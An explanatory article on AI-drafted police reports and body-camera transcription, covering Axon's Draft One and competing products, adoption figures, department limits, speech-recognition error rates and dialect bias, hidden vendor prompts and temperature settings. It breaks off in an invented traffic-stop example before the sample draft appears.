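# AI-drafted police reports and AI analysis of body-camera footage

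## What police reports are for, and which AI tools now draft them

An AI-drafted police report is an incident report whose first version is written by software, usually from the audio of an officer's body-worn camera. The officer corrects the text, signs it and files it as their own account. Police departments in the United States began adopting this software in large numbers in 2024. The most popular product, Draft One, comes from Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser and supplies more body cameras to American police than anyone else. Related programs summarize the footage or search it for specific people, objects and moments.

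Police chiefs want the software mainly because officers spend much of each shift typing and many departments cannot fill their vacancies. Critics, including civil-liberties groups and some prosecutors and defense lawyers, worry about what happens when other people later use the reports to decide on arrests, charges and bail.

### Who reads a police report

Most American police reports combine a form and a narrative. The form has fixed fields for the date, place, people and suspected offense. The AI tools draft the narrative, a prose account of what happened, usually written in the first person from the officer's point of view.

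A supervisor, normally a sergeant, reads the finished report first and can send it back for correction. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write*, a late-2024 piece by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, University of South Carolina researcher Ian Adams suggested that AI drafts might help at this step even if officers write no faster, because better-written reports could be sent back less often.

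After an arrest without a warrant, a judge must decide whether the officer had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. Judges usually decide this from written documents. *Cops are using AI to write reports* (Murphy and O'Brien, 2024) cites Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies policing technology, as saying that a police report is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees, especially in misdemeanor cases. Ferguson also told ABC 17 News that a report can influence whether a judge holds someone without bond.

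Prosecutors read the report to decide whether to take the case and what to charge. They must also give the defense any information that points toward innocence, so omitting a fact from the report can cause as much trouble as including a false one. Rebecca Baum, an assistant district attorney in San Mateo County, California, raised the problem of missing details with KQED. Body-camera audio does not capture a witness's demeanor, signs of intoxication or injuries, and she wanted officers to stay closely involved in the writing so that reports would include these details.

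The defense lawyer receives the report in discovery, when the prosecution must hand over material. Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so the lawyer often has to advise a client on a plea offer before anyone has questioned the officer under oath. That advice depends heavily on how convincing the report looks.

Finally, officers routinely reread their reports to refresh their memory before they testify, which may be months later. Keith Nachbar, a defense attorney in Casper, Wyoming, described the danger of this to Fedore (2026), in *Wyoming Police Departments Testing AI To Generate Reports, Look At Evidence*. After six months, an officer may not remember whether a suspect reached toward his waistband or into it. If the software put the wrong version in the draft and the officer missed the error, the officer may come to believe it and repeat it in court. Cross-examination may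 not expose the error, because the officer would be neither lying nor unsure.

Cities also compile crime statistics from police reports, and those statistics can affect property values and municipal budgets (American Civil Liberties Union [ACLU], 2024).

Body-camera video can resolve an error in a police report only if somebody watches it. Captain Ian White of the Campbell police in California told KQED that such errors should be easy to resolve because the recording is the "gold standard" of evidence. Axon's cameras have recorded over 60 million hours of footage, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and a person watching for 2,000 hours a year would need 30,000 years to see it all. Gay Woodhouse, a former federal prosecutor and Wyoming attorney general, told Fedore about investigations in which her colleagues worked nights and weekends to get through hundreds of hours of pole-camera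 video. Federal drug cases can justify that effort, but a trespassing charge rarely does, and if four officers attended there may be four recordings of the same half hour. A page of narrative takes a couple of minutes to read, and a reader who notices nothing odd in it has little reason to open the video.

The report also contains things that no camera records. Mike Vranish, the police chief in Evanston, Wyoming, told Fedore that a camera cannot smell gunpowder in a room or alcohol on a driver's breath. It also doesn't record what the officer already knew on arrival, or why the officer decided to search one person and let another go. Ferguson calls the report "an accountability mechanism" because the officer has to justify a use of state power in it. Nachbar thinks that writing the report itself helps with accountability, because a conscientious officer has to ask whether each sentence is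 true before defending it under oath. An officer who reviews a draft can ask the same question, but about a sentence that already reads as finished.

### Cameras, language models and hallucination

A body-worn camera is a small camera on an officer's uniform that records video and sound of encounters. Officers, supervisors and prosecutors can view the recordings in a storage system, which for Axon's customers is the company's Evidence.com service. Many departments adopted the cameras to have a record of an encounter besides the officer's word. The two accounts were never fully independent, since many officers replay their video before they write. An AI draft makes them less independent because it starts from the recording's audio, so agreement between the report and the recording is weaker evidence that either is complete.

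A large language model, trained on large amounts of text, writes the draft one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, given all the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text until the passage is complete. According to the ACLU's December 2024 description of Draft One, the officer selects a video file, speech-recognition software transcribes its sound, and OpenAI's model GPT-4 turns the transcript into a first-person narrative in the usual style of a police report. The model works only from the transcript, its instructions, and the patterns it absorbed in training.

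Those patterns account for much of the fluency and also for the characteristic error, hallucination. A hallucination is a statement in AI output that the source material does not support. For example, reports of drunk-driving stops very often mention a smell of alcohol, so a model may add that phrase where it usually appears, even if nobody on the recording mentioned a smell. Murphy and O'Brien report Ferguson's concern that such falsehoods are convincing and hard to notice.

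The best-known example from policing does not fit the definition neatly. According to Fedore, a Utah newspaper reported that the police chief of Heber City had told the city council about another department, where a camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The software produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog. The story has been retold several times, but if it is accurate, the software took the frog from the film's dialogue on the recording and treated it as part of the encounter. An error like this is unlikely to hurt anyone, since no officer would sign the report. Nachbar's waistband example is more serious because either version would look normal in a report.

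### The products and their prices

Axon announced Draft One on April 23, 2024, and said that officers in trials had saved roughly an hour of paperwork a day, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024). Independent researchers have since tested that claim, with mixed results. Axon promotes the tool as a way to ease staffing shortages. Rick Smith, its founder and chief executive, told shareholders in August 2024 that many departments were 15 or 20% below their target strength, and that chiefs saw reducing the time officers spend typing as a way to make up for some of the missing officers.

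Axon had a large advantage before it wrote any of this software. The company began in 1993 as a maker of electroshock weapons, according to Westword, and then expanded into body cameras, in-car cameras and the software that stores evidence and police records. A department that already keeps its video with Axon can add report drafting without moving its files. "Our differentiation is not the models," Smith wrote in the annual report, because every company can get good models, while Axon has the equipment that officers already wear. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that companies bundle their products and so make it easier for police to buy more technology than they need or than the public is comfortable with.

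Axon sells Draft One in bundles, which makes its price hard to isolate. The earliest version of Axon's Officer Safety Plan cost $99 per user per month and covered a Taser, a body camera and evidence management, according to Covering Companies' *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025). Draft One comes at the highest tier, with an add-on that Axon sells as the AI Era Plan. KQED found in the contract for East Palo Alto, a small city in Silicon Valley, that Draft One cost about $70 per body camera per month, or about $40,000 a year. The city's police department had a budget for 36 sworn officers, so the software cost roughly $1,100 a year per position. The monthly price is high for one program, at about 70% of what Axon once charged for the Taser, camera and evidence management together. Whether it is worth paying depends on time savings, and the police chief, Jeff Liu, was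 enthusiastic on the condition that the software speed up reports "without compromising accuracy".

Axon has continued to add features around Draft One, extending its software to the rest of the report and to some of the people who read it. In the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Smith described Form One, which fills in web forms from a department's digital evidence, and Brief One, which he said was more for investigators, commanders and prosecutors.

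Several smaller companies compete. George Cheng and Dylan Nguyen started Code Four, which markets itself as an AI detective, in April 2025 while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its software turns body-camera recordings into narratives, transcribes interviews and helps investigators sort evidence. Truleo's original product analyzes large quantities of body-camera footage to check whether officers behave professionally, and the company also offers a report-writing program. Murphy and O'Brien also mention a startup named Policereports.ai.

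The tools generally take in information about an incident and produce a draft for the officer to review, but the details differ by product, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Those details matter to buyers, but most buyers are poorly equipped to judge them. The Federation notes that about three-quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so have very few IT staff and usually nobody who knows about AI.

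### How many departments use them

There is no public count of the police departments that use AI to draft reports. In 2024, Axon would not tell Murphy and O'Brien how many departments used Draft One. In June 2025, Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* concluded that, without oversight or regulation, there was no way to know how many departments were using AI to help write reports. The available figures come from the companies, and most measure sales.

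In April 2025, a year after the launch, Axon (2025) said that Draft One had contributed to more than 100,000 reports. Later announcements cover the AI Era Plan or Axon's AI products as a group. Covering Companies (2025) reported that the company's president, Josh Isner, told analysts in November 2025 that AI products were on track to make up 10% of that year's new contracts with state and local police. Axon's annual report then put 2025 bookings for the plan at about $750 million, also about a tenth of the company's total of $7.4 billion. In May 2026 Isner said that AI bookings in the first quarter were 140% higher than a year before and that "nearly all large domestic law enforcement agencies" now included AI in their purchases. For the second quarter, Axon (2026) reported that AI Era revenue had grown by nearly 700%.

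These are company figures. Bookings are orders, including contracts that customers may be able to cancel, and Axon expects to fulfill its total backlog over about ten years. Revenue growth looks steep partly because it starts from a low base, as Axon's finance chief, Brittany Bagley, said on the May call when she gave a similar percentage. The AI products also do more than write reports. Axon Assistant, which translates conversations and answers questions about department policy, went live at more than 500 agencies within months of its launch. A department could buy the plan mostly for the translation and rarely use Draft One. Isner's remark is about large agencies, which are a small minority of all agencies but employ a much larger share of the officers.

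Cheng told Fedore in August 2026 that about 165 law enforcement agencies were using Code Four's technology, mostly for investigations and report writing, with California, Utah and North Carolina among the earliest states. This figure also comes from the company itself. It amounts to a little under 1% of the roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States, sixteen months after two students began the project.

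Together, the figures leave little doubt that police are buying these tools quickly, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of American police reports now begin as AI drafts.

Use abroad is even harder to measure. International customers brought in 20% of Axon's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and revenue from them had more than doubled in a year. But that revenue includes sales of Tasers, cameras and counter-drone equipment, so it doesn't show whether police in the United Kingdom or anywhere else abroad draft reports with AI. Axon is also looking for customers outside the police, and Isner said in May that Draft One was becoming ready for private companies.

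### What each department allows

Departments that use Draft One have set very different limits on it. Oklahoma City's department, with 1,170 officers, was among the cautious ones. It showed the tool to local prosecutors before trying it, and they advised care with high-stakes cases. As of August 2024, the department used it only for minor incidents that did not lead to an arrest. "So no arrests, no felonies, no violent crimes," Captain Jason Bussert told Murphy and O'Brien.

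Even within that limit, the software added to what the officer remembered. Sergeant Matt Gilmore and his police dog had searched for a group of suspects for nearly an hour. Writing the report would normally have taken him another 30 to 45 minutes, but Draft One produced a narrative in eight seconds. It included the color of the car the suspects had run from, which another officer had mentioned but Gilmore did not remember hearing. Gilmore saw this as an advantage of the software. The detail probably made the report a better record of the search, but it also made the report a less accurate statement of what Gilmore himself remembered.

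By contrast, the police chief of Lafayette, Indiana, Scott Galloway, let every officer use Draft One on any kind of case from the pilot onward. Fort Collins, Colorado, also allowed it for any type of report, although officers found that it worked poorly in the noise of the downtown bar district.

The argument for a limit like Oklahoma City's is that a department can learn the software's faults where mistakes do the least harm. Oklahoma City excluded every arrest, which kept AI drafts away from judges ruling on probable cause. A rule that barred only felonies would sound almost as careful, but it would allow AI drafts in misdemeanor arrests, where, according to Ferguson, the judge is most likely to see nothing except the report. Felony defendants face worse consequences, but their lawyers also have more reason to watch the full video.

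KQED reported that police departments in five California cities, Fresno, Campbell, San Mateo, Bishop and East Palo Alto, had begun to use or test Draft One by the fall of 2024, but it did not say which offenses each department allowed it for. It described an East Palo Alto officer, Wendy Venegas, using the tool after a domestic disturbance involving a 14-year-old girl, her boyfriend and her father. Venegas had interviewed the girl in Spanish. Draft One understood only English at the time, and the draft confused who was speaking and who was related to whom. Venegas thought such mistakes were small and easy to correct, but she had been at the scene. For a prosecutor or judge who had not, the family relationships would be central to the case.

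Michigan departments started later, and by September 2026 a "small but growing number" had turned to AI for help with reports, according to Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (Daily Press, 2026) reports that Mike Collier, the assistant chief in Portage, credits Draft One with saving hours of work and making reports more accurate, because officers now describe aloud what they see. Collier mentioned no restriction by offense, though Portage may have one. Portage was also fully staffed for the first time in 20 years, so a shortage of officers cannot be the only reason departments buy these tools. But Ron Wiles, who directs the Michigan Association of Chiefs of Police, saw "a lot of pitfalls", and Kym Worthy, the prosecutor for Wayne County, which includes Detroit, wrote to the county's police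 chiefs that AI errors could jeopardize cases.

Three Wyoming cities were testing AI tools in August 2026, and Fedore reported no settled rule in any of them on which offenses the tools could be used for. Evanston was trying Code Four but had not bought it. Vranish said the department would have to add AI rules to its policy manual before keeping the tool permanently, and he expected that a person would always have to verify the output. Sheridan was testing AI for both reports and evidence. Casper chose Truleo. Casper Star-Tribune's *This is why Casper Police chose their AI partner* reported that, according to police, officers would use a very limited version of what the company advertises. The limit apparently applies to the software's functions rather than to the offenses it can be used for. Casper Star-Tribune's *The ACLU has concerns about an AI technology Casper cops are testing* reported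 that questions about oversight and transparency remained unanswered as the department went ahead.

Elsewhere in the state, Park County's agencies decided against using the tools. Jim Rhea, the police chief in Powell, told Baker in *AI-written police reports?* that many agencies see AI drafting as a way to save time, but he called it "a report integrity issue". He gave the example of the affidavit of probable cause, the sworn statement that supports an arrest and that an officer may later have to explain on the witness stand. He said a document like that "needs to be from the officer".

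## From recording to transcript

Before Draft One can write a narrative, other software has to turn the recording into text, which it does automatically. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the audio uploads as soon as the officer stops recording, Axon's Auto-Transcribe software converts it, and the officer can ask for a draft five minutes after the recording ends. The officer can use several recordings for one draft, including ones not made with an Axon camera.

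The language model receives the auto-transcript and any details the officer types or dictates. In Axon's own records system, it also gets the form fields the officer has already filled in. It does not get the audio or video, so it can't check a strange line against the recording as a detective could. Transcription errors therefore matter more here than in most other uses of a transcript. Because the model writes fluent prose even from garbled input, it may turn a garbled line into a clear but false sentence. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, warned on behalf of the ACLU that transcript errors could compound the language model's own errors in this way.

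### How software turns sound into text

Many modern speech recognizers generate text the way the language models that write the drafts do, except that each word choice also depends on the sound. Whisper, an OpenAI model used in much of the research on police audio, receives sound as a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. When a siren covers a word, the words already transcribed usually narrow the possibilities. But when the sound is very poor, the model may produce a common phrase instead of what the person said.

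The transcript also has to show who was speaking, which requires a step called diarization. Field, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, built a simple version for body-camera footage. Their software cut the audio into overlapping quarter-second pieces and scored each for whether it contained speech and whether the speaker was the officer wearing the camera. It then joined neighboring pieces that passed both tests. The method often failed when someone else spoke close to the camera, and it sometimes scored a second officer as more like a member of the public.

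### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure a transcript by its word error rate. They compare it with a careful human transcript and count three kinds of mistake: substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). The formula is

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

Suppose an officer at the roadside asks to search a car, and the driver answers, "You can't look in the trunk." The software writes, "You can look in the trunk." The transcript has one substitution in six words, so the word error rate is about 17%. The driver has refused a search, but the transcript records consent, which would let the officer search without a warrant or probable cause. The mistake is easy to make because many Americans barely pronounce the "t" in "can't". If the software had kept "can't" but written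 "a trunk" instead of "the trunk", the error rate would have been the same, but the refusal would still have been clear.

Such an error barely shows in the error rate for a whole encounter. One wrong word in ten minutes of talk at 150 words a minute gives an error rate of less than 0.1%.

Word error rate also ignores who is speaking, so a transcript that attributes a passenger's words to the driver scores zero errors if the words themselves are correct. Researchers usually remove punctuation before they count errors, though punctuation can matter in law. Stanley cites the case of a Louisiana suspect who asked detectives for a lawyer and addressed them as "dog". In 2017 the state's supreme court declined to hear his appeal, and one justice wrote that a reference to a "lawyer dog" was too ambiguous to count as a request for a lawyer. A transcript of the suspect's sentence would get the same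 score with or without a comma after "lawyer".

### Accuracy on police recordings

In an early benchmark, Field and colleagues had human transcripts of 1,040 traffic stops by one department and tested speech recognizers on 20 of the stops. The best was a version of Whisper that they had trained further on the department's footage. Its error rate was 12 to 13% for officers and 44 to 49% for drivers and passengers. Without the extra training, Whisper got about two-thirds to three-quarters of the drivers' and passengers' words wrong. They were farther from the microphone and spoke in short bursts, and even the human transcribers often marked their speech as unintelligible.

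The gap was partly good news for the researchers, who wanted to check how officers behave. Software that transcribed officers well and everyone else badly would let them do that with less intrusion on the public. But police reports need accurate transcripts of other people's speech too, because much of a report concerns what a driver, victim or witness told the officer.

In the same test, the software made more errors when it had to find the officer's speech itself. The error rate for officers was about 13% when people had already marked which stretches of sound were the officer's, and 32% when the software had to find them.

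Speech recognition has since become much better at getting the words right. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four AI systems, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 27 British body-camera recordings published by police forces or news outlets. Word error rates ranged from 5.7 to 13.7%. But between 28 and 48% of utterances, depending on the system, were either missing or labelled with the wrong role (officer, member of the public or other). Mustafa and Husain list attributing another speaker's threats to a suspect among the worst errors that could enter a record.

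These figures are rough. The recordings total only 118 minutes, and many show severe incidents that had made the news, so they are probably harder to transcribe than footage from an average shift. But the researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's output, which may lower the measured error rates of systems that make similar choices. The error rates also combine officers with everybody else, so they don't show whether the gap that Field and colleagues found has closed.

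Noise makes all of this worse. *Towards AI-Driven Policing*, a 2025 study that ran body-camera audio through speech-separation software, found that overlapping speech reduced accuracy. It also points out that voices overlap most in the complex, high-stakes incidents that police managers most want to review. Stanley relays reports from Draft One customers that the software did worse with pursuits, traffic accidents, long interviews and radio chatter.

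Police radio is especially hard to transcribe, and it often plays from the officer's shoulder during an encounter. Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, tested two leading open models on radio traffic from Baltimore and Chicago and found error rates of 34 to 44%. Many of the errors were ordinary English phrases. One model turned "10-4", the code for "understood", into "what you are paying for", and the call sign "Charlie 22" into "are they playing too". Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, found that Whisper consistently missed the numbers in police codes and words from the police phonetic alphabet, such as "Adam" for A. Both groups worked from recordings of the broadcasts, so a radio that a body camera picks up across a noisy street could be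 even harder to transcribe.

A recognizer assigns a probability to every word it writes, so it might be able to flag doubtful passages. Chaparala and colleagues tried this and found that the probabilities barely separated good radio transcripts from bad ones. They got better results by asking a separate language model whether each transcript sounded like plausible police radio. That method would catch "are they playing too" but would be much weaker against a mistake that sounds like something a person would say to the police.

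Such mistakes seem to be common. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley used a version of Whisper to transcribe interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, in England, who speak Punjabi English. The overall error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. Nearly a third of the substitutions changed the meaning and still made sense in context. So about one word in 50 was wrong in a way that a person checking the text might not notice, even though the recordings were clean and each had been edited down to a single voice.

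### Accents and dialects

In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognizers and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites that result and reports its own smaller test of the 2022 versions of four commercial systems. Error rates in that test were 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, but each group had only four people, all reading from word lists.

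*FairLENS* (Wang, Cusick and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 speech recognizers on recordings of more than 2,300 native English speakers, some of them acting out police encounters in front of Axon body cameras. Eight of the ten researchers worked at Axon. The recognizers made more errors with Asian, Black and teenage speakers and with Southern accents. Outdoor noise widened the gap for several groups, including teenagers, Southerners and Hispanic speakers. The researchers concluded that fairness needed more work before police could use such software with little human supervision. Truleo, the company that Casper later chose, had the lowest average error rate on the recordings of people speaking alone, though its lead over Amazon and Microsoft was small.

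All of those systems date from 2023 or earlier. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer and larger models had closed the gap, using 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. Over that period, the gap between standard accents and the accent the systems handled worst shrank significantly in only two of eight sets of recordings. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against standard southern British, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English against mainstream American.

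That study did not cover African American English. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined two of the dialect's regular features in interviews with 223 speakers. Speakers may leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and may drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" becomes "tes". The missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance. The dropped consonant mostly affected only the word it belonged to, so it barely changed the average over many words. Larger models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

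Field and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white drivers, but they had only 20 stops, and one bad recording could have skewed the result. In their data, distance from the microphone reduced transcription accuracy far more than dialect did in any other test of Black and white speakers. Both distance and dialect may reduce accuracy for a Black driver sitting in a car.

### Words that nobody spoke

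Speech recognizers also hallucinate. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarizes the best-known findings. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented content, that roughly 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, and that long pauses made hallucinations more likely. In a 2025 experiment, a later version of Whisper produced text for 40% of clips that contained no speech.

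Whisper is not the only model that invents words. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people check the output of seven leading speech recognition models on corporate earnings calls, and every model did so. The rates, from 21 to 44% of utterances, are far above normal because the researchers chose audio on which the models disagreed. The most frequently invented phrases included "okay", "yeah", "yes" and "thank you". The researchers counted filler words like these as mostly minor errors, which is fair for an earnings call. But if an officer at a traffic stop asks, "Mind if I take a look?" and gets no answer, an invented "okay" would look like consent in the transcript.

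Field and colleagues found that Whisper sometimes invented text when transcribing police footage. When a driver said something partly unintelligible about an item that had "expired" in December, Whisper wrote, "The fire started in December." After Whisper was trained further on police footage, its inventions were harder to spot without the audio because they fitted the conversation.

None of these studies tested Axon's Auto-Transcribe under its own name, so its accuracy could be better or worse than these figures.

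### Advice to speak for the transcript

Axon acknowledges in its guide that transcripts can contain misheard words and may not include everything about an incident. Recordings with poor sound are labeled "File not recommended" when the officer chooses which ones to draft from. In May 2026, Draft One supported only English, although Axon planned to add more languages.

The guide also advises officers to change how they talk. As far as the situation allows, they should say aloud what they see and what they are deciding, starting on the drive to the call. They should repeat people's answers, especially in noisy places, because "your body camera always hears your words best". They should ask questions to get more information into the transcript. Officers who know another language should translate aloud so that the draft can use their translation.

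This is sensible advice for getting a better draft, and some of it is good policing anyway. An officer who says, "I'm stopping him because he matches the description," has put the reason on record before knowing how the stop will turn out. The person stopped can hear the reason and dispute it on the same recording. Repeating someone's answer back gives them a chance to correct a misunderstanding.

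But the advice also gives the officer more control over how events are described. Officers are already closest to the microphone, and now they also describe what other people do and restate what they say. Suppose a driver mumbles, "I had, like, one with dinner," and the officer replies, "So you've been drinking tonight." If the driver's words are too faint to transcribe, the officer's summary may be all that reaches the draft. The transcript would look much the same whether the driver nodded, stayed silent or was too nervous to object.

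Translation carries a greater risk, because the officer's English is the only version that Draft One can use. An officer who speaks some Spanish may get the gist right but miss the difference between "he pushed me" and "he pushed past me". The Spanish stays on the recording, but an English-speaking prosecutor or judge would need an interpreter to check the translation. The East Palo Alto officer could catch the draft's mistakes about the family, but she would have had more trouble finding errors in her own translation.

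Speaking aloud can also affect the people at the scene. After a domestic assault, the suspect in the next room may overhear an officer repeating the victim's account. Officers who ask more questions also get more answers, many of which prosecutors can use against the person who gave them.

Some critics and researchers would still like officers to talk more, as long as the account is clearly their own. Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken narrative after an incident, software transcribe and lightly tidy it, and departments keep the audio. Ian Adams, the University of South Carolina researcher, made a related suggestion on RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, a podcast for justice professionals. He wants officers to start with their own notes or spoken words, let the software shape them, and then edit every sentence.

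Draft One now lets officers do part of this. Before it writes, it suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can speak or type them in. An officer can also skip the recording and draft from narration alone. But Axon does not store what the officer says or types at this stage, and the audit trail, the system's log of who did what, shows only that the officer added something. An account spoken at the desk therefore survives only as the software rewrote it, unlike what an officer says on camera at the scene, which stays with the footage.

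## From transcript to draft narrative

Once the transcript is ready, the officer goes through a few screens before Draft One writes anything. On the first, according to Axon's guide, the officer picks recordings from a list of their own uploads from the past 24 hours. A department can also let officers draft from colleagues' footage. The narrative opens with the recording's date and the name of the person who made it, so the officer has to check that the name is right.

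On the second screen, the officer enters the type of incident (impaired driving, missing person and so on), the charge level, from none to felony, and whether there was an arrest. Departments can block drafting for any of these, and Draft One blocks felonies and arrests by default. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Axon at the time, wrote in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* that the model does not use these answers, so that the draft reflects the transcript and does not draw conclusions about the suspect. This is sensible, since words such as "felony" and "impaired driving" would make stock phrases more likely. But the precaution may not work in Axon's own records system, where the model also gets the form fields. Axon recommends filling in every field first, and one of them may name the suspected offense.

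The officer then chooses a length of about 200, 300 to 500, or 600 to 800 words. At 150 words a minute, half an hour of talk comes to 4,500 words, so a 500-word draft is a ninth as long as its source, and the model selects what to keep. A 600-word draft of a 90-second conversation would be longer than the conversation itself. Axon shows a message recommending suitable lengths when the transcript is brief.

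The officer then sees the questions about missing details and a box for spoken or typed notes. Axon tells officers to treat the notes as an informal memo, since Draft One will "weave them into your final narrative". Officers can skip this step. When the draft appears, they can make it shorter or longer, add details, discard it, or insert it into the report and start editing. The draft is in the first person unless the department has chosen the third.

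### The vendor's hidden instructions

The model's three main inputs are the transcript, the officer's notes, and instructions that the vendor wrote. The officer can read the transcript and the notes, but not the instructions.

In a webinar that Stanley quotes, an Axon executive told prosecutors in general terms what instructions the model receives. He called them a "law enforcement layer" on top of OpenAI's model, covering what a good police report looks like, which information to include or leave out, and when to ask the officer for more. Kulkarni and colleagues mention "a carefully designed prompt" with detailed instructions about quality and safety but did not publish it.

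The wording of such instructions can change a draft considerably. Suppose two witnesses contradict each other on the recording. If a vendor tells the model to report only what each person said, the draft would probably keep both versions, while an instruction to write a clear account of the incident in order would make a single story more likely. Stanley's worst case is an instruction to tell the story so that the officer does not appear to violate the Constitution. He has no evidence that any vendor uses such an instruction, but he argues that the public cannot rule it out.

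Vendors have a commercial reason to keep their background instructions private. On the RTI International podcast, Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at RTI, called the instructions part of each vendor's "secret sauce". Axon's chief executive has told shareholders that every company can buy access to the same models. Good instructions are therefore among the few things a competitor would have to work out for itself. Secrecy may also make the software slightly harder to manipulate. In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) include prompt injection among the risks of using language models in policing in England and Wales. In prompt injection, somebody words an input so that it overrides the developer's instructions.

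On the same podcast, Ian Adams sympathized with the commercial argument because he is protective of the custom instructions he has written for his own ChatGPT account, but he thought it fails for police reports. He counted three components that produce a report: the underlying data, the instructions and the model. When two of them are hidden, the public, the police department and the officer who signs the report can't see most of what produced a legal document. He noted that California's new disclosure law does not require vendors to reveal the instructions. Calder and colleagues add that this creates a risk for the prosecution, because a court may ask whose version of events a generated statement tells if nobody can produce the instructions.

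Adams's argument is stronger, partly because a vendor could show its instructions to a judge or an outside auditor in confidence, without giving them to competitors. Reading the instructions would not be enough, though, because one that looks harmless, such as "be concise", may still cause the model to omit a suspect's explanation. Stanley therefore wants experts to be able to experiment with these systems as well as inspect them.

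### Turning off "creativity"

Axon mainly answers the worry about invented details by saying that it has turned off the model's creativity. According to its blog post *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024), this prevents "speculation or embellishments". Axon's marketing paper *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* quotes a customer, Sergeant Bob Younger of the Fort Collins police, who had worried that the software would fill in blanks with assumptions but found "just the facts".

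Language models have no setting called creativity. Axon almost certainly means the temperature, a number that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. The model first gives every candidate word a score. The software then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / [sum over all candidates j of exp(z(j) / T)]

Here z(i) is the score of word i, T is the temperature and p(i) is the probability that the software picks that word. Dividing by a small T stretches the differences between scores, so the highest-scoring word gets nearly all the probability. When T is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software just picks the highest-scoring word.

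Suppose a witness says, "He came at me with a bottle," but a siren covers the last word. The model has to finish the sentence, and it gives "knife" a score of 2, "bat" a score of 1 and "bottle" a score of 0. (A real model would score many thousands of candidates.)

| Temperature | "knife" | "bat" | "bottle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | less than 0.01% |

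At a temperature of 1, the software writes the correct word about one time in eleven. At 0.2, it almost always writes "knife" instead. Changing the temperature never changes how the model ranks the possible words, and the formula doesn't account for what happened on the street. If the model's top-ranked word is wrong, a low temperature makes the software write it more often.

A low temperature is still a reasonable choice for police work because it prevents the software from occasionally picking an unlikely word at random and makes faults easier to reproduce and study. However, it can also hide uncertainty, a drawback that Axon's materials do not mention. An officer who generated the draft twice at a higher temperature might get "knife" once and "bat" once and would know that the word was uncertain, whereas at a low temperature both drafts would use the same word.

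The right output here is a gap for the officer to fill. Whether the model leaves one depends mostly on its instructions and training.

### An invented traffic stop

Axon calls these gaps INSERT statements, which are bracketed placeholders that the model writes where the report needs information that isn't in the transcript. The example below is invented, but its draft follows the form of a sample in Axon's marketing paper. Officer Lowe stops a car at night, and her partner walks to the passenger side without speaking. The table compares the auto-transcript with what happened.

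| Line | Label | Auto-transcript | At the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer | Evening. I'm stopping you because your left tail light's out. | Lowe is at the driver's window. The driver is a woman, with a man beside her. |
| 2 | Speaker 2 | Oh. I think it was working this morning. | The driver is speaking. |
| 3 | Officer | License and registration, please. | Lowe smells alcohol but does not mention it. |
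| 4 | Officer | Anything to drink tonight? | She is looking at the driver. |
| 5 | Speaker 2 | I had two beers. | The passenger answers, about himself. |
| 6 | Speaker 2 | I had maybe one, around five. Nothing since. | The driver answers. |
| 7 | Officer | Whose bag is that in the back? | Lowe points at a closed backpack. |
| 8 | Speaker 2 | Not mine. I think it might be my cousin's. | The driver is speaking. |
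| 9 | Officer | Mind if I take a look? | The driver shrugs and looks at the passenger. |
| 10 | Officer | All right. Step out for me. | The driver gets out. |

The software might produce this draft:

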